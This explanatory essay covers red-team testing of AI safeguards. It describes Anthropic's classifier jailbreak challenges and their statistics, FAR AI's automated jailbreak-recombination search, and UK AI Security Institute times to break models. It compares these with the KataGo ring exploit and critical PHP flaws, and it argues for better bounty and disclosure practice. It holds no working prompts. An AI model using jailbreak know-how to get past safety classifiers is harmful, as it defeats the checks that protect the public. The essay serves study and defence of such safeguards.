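Language models such as Anthropic's Claude answer questions in ordinary language, and developers train them to refuse dangerous requests, like those for help with chemical weapons. A jailbreak is an input that gets past these safeguards, and a universal jailbreak is a single strategy that works on most or all dangerous questions in an area. As a further defence, Anthropic added classifiers that screen users' questions and the model's answers.

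Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes two tests in which people tried to get detailed answers to a list of forbidden questions.

| | Private test | Public challenge, February 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Who took part | 183 invited testers | Anyone; Anthropic counted 339 people |
| Duration | Two months | Seven days |
| Time spent | Over 3,000 hours | About 3,700 hours |
| Forbidden questions | 10 | 8 |
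| Reward | Up to $15,000 | $10,000 and $20,000, announced on the third day |
| First person to get all the answers | Nobody | On the sixth day |
| Universal jailbreaks | None | One, and one borderline case |

Four people answered all eight questions in the public challenge. Anthropic paid them $55,000 in total, or about $15 for each hour that all the participants combined spent on the challenge.

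The two results look contradictory, but they could come from equally strong defences. If people find a universal jailbreak once in 3,700 hours on average, the chance that 3,000 hours turn up none is

e^(−3000/3700) ≈ 44%

The private test also had two more questions and used an earlier prototype that refused too many harmless requests, so it was probably harder to beat.

Participants in the public challenge had two advantages that Wang's adversary also had against KataGo. Anthropic left the classifiers unchanged all week, and participants quickly learned from an automatic grader whether an answer counted. Participants could also see partial progress, since all 339 people Anthropic counted passed the first question and four passed the eighth.

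Whether such a test finds "nothing" depends on what counts as a success. The programmer Simon Willison was disappointed that the private test covered only universal jailbreaks, because a strategy that worked on only some of the questions would also reveal a worrying gap.

### Later rounds

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes four further rounds of paid testing at Anthropic, each against a different version of the defence. An attack counted as high-risk if it answered more than five of eight questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. The last column of the table counts attacks that reached this level of detail on all eight.

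| Defence | Attempts | High-risk attacks | Attacks per 100,000 attempts | Universal attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screens questions and answers separately | 695,000 | 13 | 1.9 | 4 |
| Screens each answer together with its question | 226,000 | 2 | 0.9 | 1 |
| Adds a cheap first check | 569,000 | 5 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Also uses the model's internal activations | 198,000 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |

Testers reported an average of 27 hours for each universal attack on the first version and 100 hours for the only one they found on the second. They spent about 1,736 hours testing the final version and found one high-risk attack, which took 30 hours.

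The rates suggest that the defence improved, but the last one is based on a single discovery. If the final version had been as weak as the first, 198,000 attempts would have produced 3.7 high-risk attacks on average, and the chance of finding one or none would have been about 12 percent. The chance of finding no universal attack would then have been about 32 percent. These figures also can't show that the final version was stronger than the two before it. The comparison is rough because the questions, the rewards and the guarded models changed between rounds.

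The third version shows why failing to find a flaw doesn't prove there is none. Paid testers made 569,000 attempts and found no universal jailbreak. Cunningham and colleagues add in a footnote that experts outside the bounty programme did find some, with substantial effort and automated tools.

### Fixed tests, automated search and people

The easiest way to test a defence is to run a fixed set of known attacks. Anthropic generated 10,000 jailbreak prompts, which succeeded 86 percent of the time against an unguarded Claude and 4.4 percent of the time against a guarded one. This kind of test doesn't measure how well the defence would hold up against someone who studies it and looks for a new way in. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports that attacks adapted in this way get past defences against jailbreaks and against prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in text that a model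 reads. Similarly, KataGo's first patch worked well against the original adversary but much less well once the adversary had trained against it.

Automated search can try far more combinations than a fixed test set contains. FAR AI built a toolkit that breaks known jailbreaks into their basic parts and recombines them. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports the results for four leading models in July 2026. FAR AI estimated that finding a strategy that worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in an area would cost an attacker $58 for Grok 4.5 and under $300 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The search found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and FAR AI put the cost for those models above $14,000.

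People did better than this search in at least some cases. FAR AI found that expert knowledge increased the number of universal jailbreaks about tenfold for some models. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) mention a universal jailbreak that got GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had withstood the automated search, to help with cyberattacks. They don't say whether OpenAI had changed the safeguards in between.

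In Go, by contrast, automated search found an exploit that no person is known to have found. Faster feedback probably explains much of the difference, since someone attacking a language model sees an answer within seconds, while the ring exploit takes more than a hundred moves to succeed. People had also published many jailbreaks, so FAR AI's toolkit could start from their discoveries, whereas the Go adversary started from random play. But automated search of language models can go beyond known techniques. In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, introduced an automated attack that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

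### How long experts need

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes research on more than 30 systems and says that the institute's testers found vulnerabilities in every system whose safeguards they tested. But the effort they needed differed 40-fold between two models released six months apart. Davies (2025), in *State of Jailbreaks*, gives the times behind such a difference as 10 minutes and 7 hours. The institute measures how long its experts take to break each model, much as Timbers and colleagues proposed measuring how much training an opponent needs before it can beat an engine.

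These times depend heavily on what the tester asks for. Davies, who works at the institute, reported about five hours for requests about biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content. Times for recent models from different companies ranged from 30 minutes to five hours. A developer could therefore accurately report seven hours for one kind of request while another kind takes minutes.

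General ability was a poor guide to safety in language models, as it had been in KataGo. Scores on capability tests explained only about 10 percent of the variation in how well models resisted jailbreaks.

Jailbreaks can still be found even when the search takes longer. In 2026 the institute found a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 within hours, according to CybersecAsia's *New AI jailbreak techniques expose limits of safety defenses prompt industry response*. This figure is second-hand and comes without details of the test, so it can't be compared directly with the earlier seven hours.

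### Seventeen years in PHP

On 21 October 2026, the developers of PHP released emergency fixes for two flaws that could let an attacker take control of a web server remotely. Both were in code that nearly every request to a PHP site uses. In *What the PHP2Shell rumors got wrong, from inside the PHP security team*, Daubois (2026) points out that the faulty mechanism behind one of them was already in PHP 5.3, released in 2009. Daubois had not seen anyone exploit those old versions, so a working attack may not have been possible for all 17 years.

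The security firm Calif reported the flaw and tells its history in *A tale of two PHP remote vulnerabilities*. The PHP Foundation, which funds much of the language's development, gives its own account in *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026).

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2004 | The researcher Stefan Esser finds a related flaw |
| 2020 | A user reports a memory problem that looks harmless |
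| 2024 | Work on an outside audit leads a developer to the first signs of the flaw, but nobody finds a way to exploit it |
| 30 July 2026 | Calif begins its audit |
| 11 August 2026 | Calif and OpenAI separately report that the flaw is critical |
| 17 October 2026 | Amazon records an attempt to exploit the flaws |
| 21 October 2026 | PHP's developers release the fixes |

By 2020, wide use had therefore revealed a symptom of the memory problem, but not the danger. PHP's developers, like Wu with the rings, knew of the weakness years before they knew what an attacker could do with it. In 2024 they had a theory of how someone might exploit it, but they found no concrete method and had more urgent bugs to fix. They also disagreed about how to fix the problem, because every option had drawbacks, and the work repeatedly stalled for months.

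The 2024 PHP audit was also inconclusive. It lasted two months and covered only the most critical parts of the code because of its budget (The PHP Foundation, *PHP Core Security Audit Results*, 2025). The auditors reported 27 findings, 17 of them related to security (heise online, *PHP security check uncovers critical vulnerabilities*).

Lack of access cannot explain this delay, because anyone can download PHP's source code. Attackers also had plenty of incentive, though the people defending PHP had little money. Better tools probably mattered a great deal in 2026. *How the security community found the PHP flaws* (Krazit, 2026) explains that Calif worked within an OpenAI programme that gave open-source projects access to otherwise restricted AI models for cybersecurity. OpenAI reported the same underlying problem on the same day, which suggests the flaw had become much easier to find, although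 the two teams may have used similar models.

AI alone doesn't seem to have been enough. The PHP Foundation had scanned the code with Anthropic's Claude Mythos earlier in the year, but it credits the reports that began in August with revealing the full danger. Calif's researchers wrote that they "were not expecting to find anything critical", because so many others had run AI-assisted audits. They succeeded within days by asking questions based on Esser's 2004 work.

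The researchers had low expectations because they deferred to the system's good record, but this time they tested it anyway. They may not have been the first to find a way in. Amazon recorded the attempted attack four days before the fixes came out, according to InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026). Whittaker (2026), in *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over*, suggests that skilled attackers had either stolen the details or found the flaws themselves. Flaws can go unreported because the people who know about them have reason to keep quiet.

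### What better testing would look like

Developers should pay for flaws, including partial ones. The Dota 2 events show that small prizes can attract many people, and Anthropic's public challenge produced four full successes for $55,000. But the first success came three days after Anthropic announced the prizes, when people had also had more time to practise, so the money may not have been the reason for it. The private test offered up to $15,000, but nobody found a universal jailbreak. Similarly, four professionals who were offered a bonus for beating ELF OpenGo found no exploit. Payment attracts more attempts, but these help only if some people try the right kind of attack.

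Testers also need a fixed copy of the system that they can query as often as they like. Wang's adversary needed about a million games against KataGo, and nobody could have played that many against AlphaGo. The developer of a language model can provide this access without releasing the model, by allowing unlimited queries to a frozen version. Davies reported that models anyone can download are about 15 times easier to jailbreak than closed ones, so publishing a model could help attackers more than testers. At present, according to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, researchers must often gain admission to a bounty programme and sign a secrecy agreement, and probing for harmful answers without permission can break a company's terms of use. Free access doesn't guarantee that testers will find a flaw, since the one in PHP was in public code for years.

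Testers should also search well outside normal use. Ordinary games seldom put a large ring in danger, and ordinary web traffic gave PHP's developers little reason to suspect an attack. Testers can't try every strange input, so they need good leads, such as Wu's ring positions and the 2020 PHP report. A developer could keep a list of such leads and assign someone who did not build the system to spend a fixed number of hours trying to turn each into an attack. In Go and PHP, this would have directed effort at the right spot years earlier. It would not have guaranteed success, since PHP's developers considered an exploit in 2024 and failed to find one.

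Testing should continue after the first discovery and the first patch. Calif kept looking after its first bug because, in its experience, the first is rarely the best, and it found two more that led to more reliable attacks. In Go, blocking the premature pass led the next adversary to the ring exploit. Another PHP flaw became public two days after the October fixes (Arghire, 2026, *PHP Readies Critical Security Updates to Patch Another RCE Flaw*). On 19 November, PHP's developers fixed seven more critical flaws, and one of these repairs completed an October fix (Arghire, 2026, *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities*).

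Testers should record their hours, methods and failures. If they find nothing in T hours, the true rate of discovery is below about 3/T per hour, with 95 percent confidence. Anthropic's private test therefore puts the rate below roughly one universal jailbreak per 1,000 hours for people with similar skills and tools. We can't do this calculation for Go engines before 2022 because nobody knows how many hours people spent trying to break them. Such a limit also doesn't apply to a different kind of search, as experts showed when they broke Anthropic's third version.

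Finally, a system's good record should not decide when testing stops. Suppose testers think there is a 90 percent chance that a universal jailbreak exists which people would find once in 3,700 hours on average. After 3,000 hours without success, the chance that it exists is still

0.9 × 0.44 / (0.9 × 0.44 + 0.1) ≈ 80%

For language models, a starting estimate of 90 percent that a flaw exists is reasonable, since the UK institute has broken every one it tested. If the starting estimate were 50 percent, it would fall to 31 percent after the same unsuccessful search. Testers who begin by trusting the system will therefore read far more into a failure to find a flaw. It is safer to fix the testing budget in advance, based on how much harm a flaw could do. A fixed budget would also have protected the run that found the ring exploit, which Wang's team nearly cancelled.

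### Objections

The most practical objection to paying people for finding flaws is the cost, much of which arises after somebody has reported one. Between July and mid-October 2026, the PHP security team published 15 vulnerabilities and also worked through more than 100 reports that were invalid, duplicates or impossible to reproduce. Daubois (2026) explains in *How the PHP Security Team Handles Your Reports* that a member of this small group must read each report and try to reproduce it before the team gives a verdict. Paying for flaws would bring in more reports, both useful and useless. Large AI companies can afford to handle them, but a project like PHP would need money for checking and repairs before it offered prizes.

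Finding flaws can be useful even if there will always be more, because repairing them can make attacks harder. For language models, the rise from 10 minutes to 7 hours shows this. The evidence from Go is less encouraging, since the last known attack on a patched KataGo needed less extra training than the ones before it.

Publishing an exploit can also help attackers. This hardly matters in Go, but it matters a great deal for a web server or a model with knowledge of weapons. PHP's developers shared the fixes privately with large web hosts before the release. Then rumours spread, and Calif mistakenly published a video of its attack, which sped up others' efforts to build one. Some systems will stay exposed for years. *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* (Greig, 2026) cites an estimate by the security group Cisco Talos that about half of the vulnerable PHP systems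 may never receive a patch. Even so, Whittaker judged that sharing the fixes privately first had largely worked, because no wave of mass attacks followed at first.

Permanent secrecy also causes problems. When the Online Go Server's moderator withheld the details of the early-passing trick, nobody else could check other engines for it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that the secrecy agreements in AI bounty programmes can prevent a tester from warning a second company whose model has the same weakness. Several companies offer no proper way to report a jailbreak. Barton-Cooper sent one of them evidence of a universal jailbreak in October 2025 and received only an automated reply. Researchers in that position may publish the jailbreak anyway, and a dishonest one could sell it.

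Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose paid reporting channels that stay open all year, with a limited period of secrecy while developers fix the flaws. Afterwards, researchers could describe their findings in general terms without releasing the full prompts or the harmful answers. An independent organisation would grade the reports and warn every affected company, making it harder for developers to play down their own flaws, as they have reason to do. In 2026 the US government's response to a jailbreak of Claude Fable 5 led to a temporary worldwide shutdown of the model, days after its launch. Anthropic then opened a reporting channel for cyber jailbreaks that requires no secrecy agreement but does not pay for reports.
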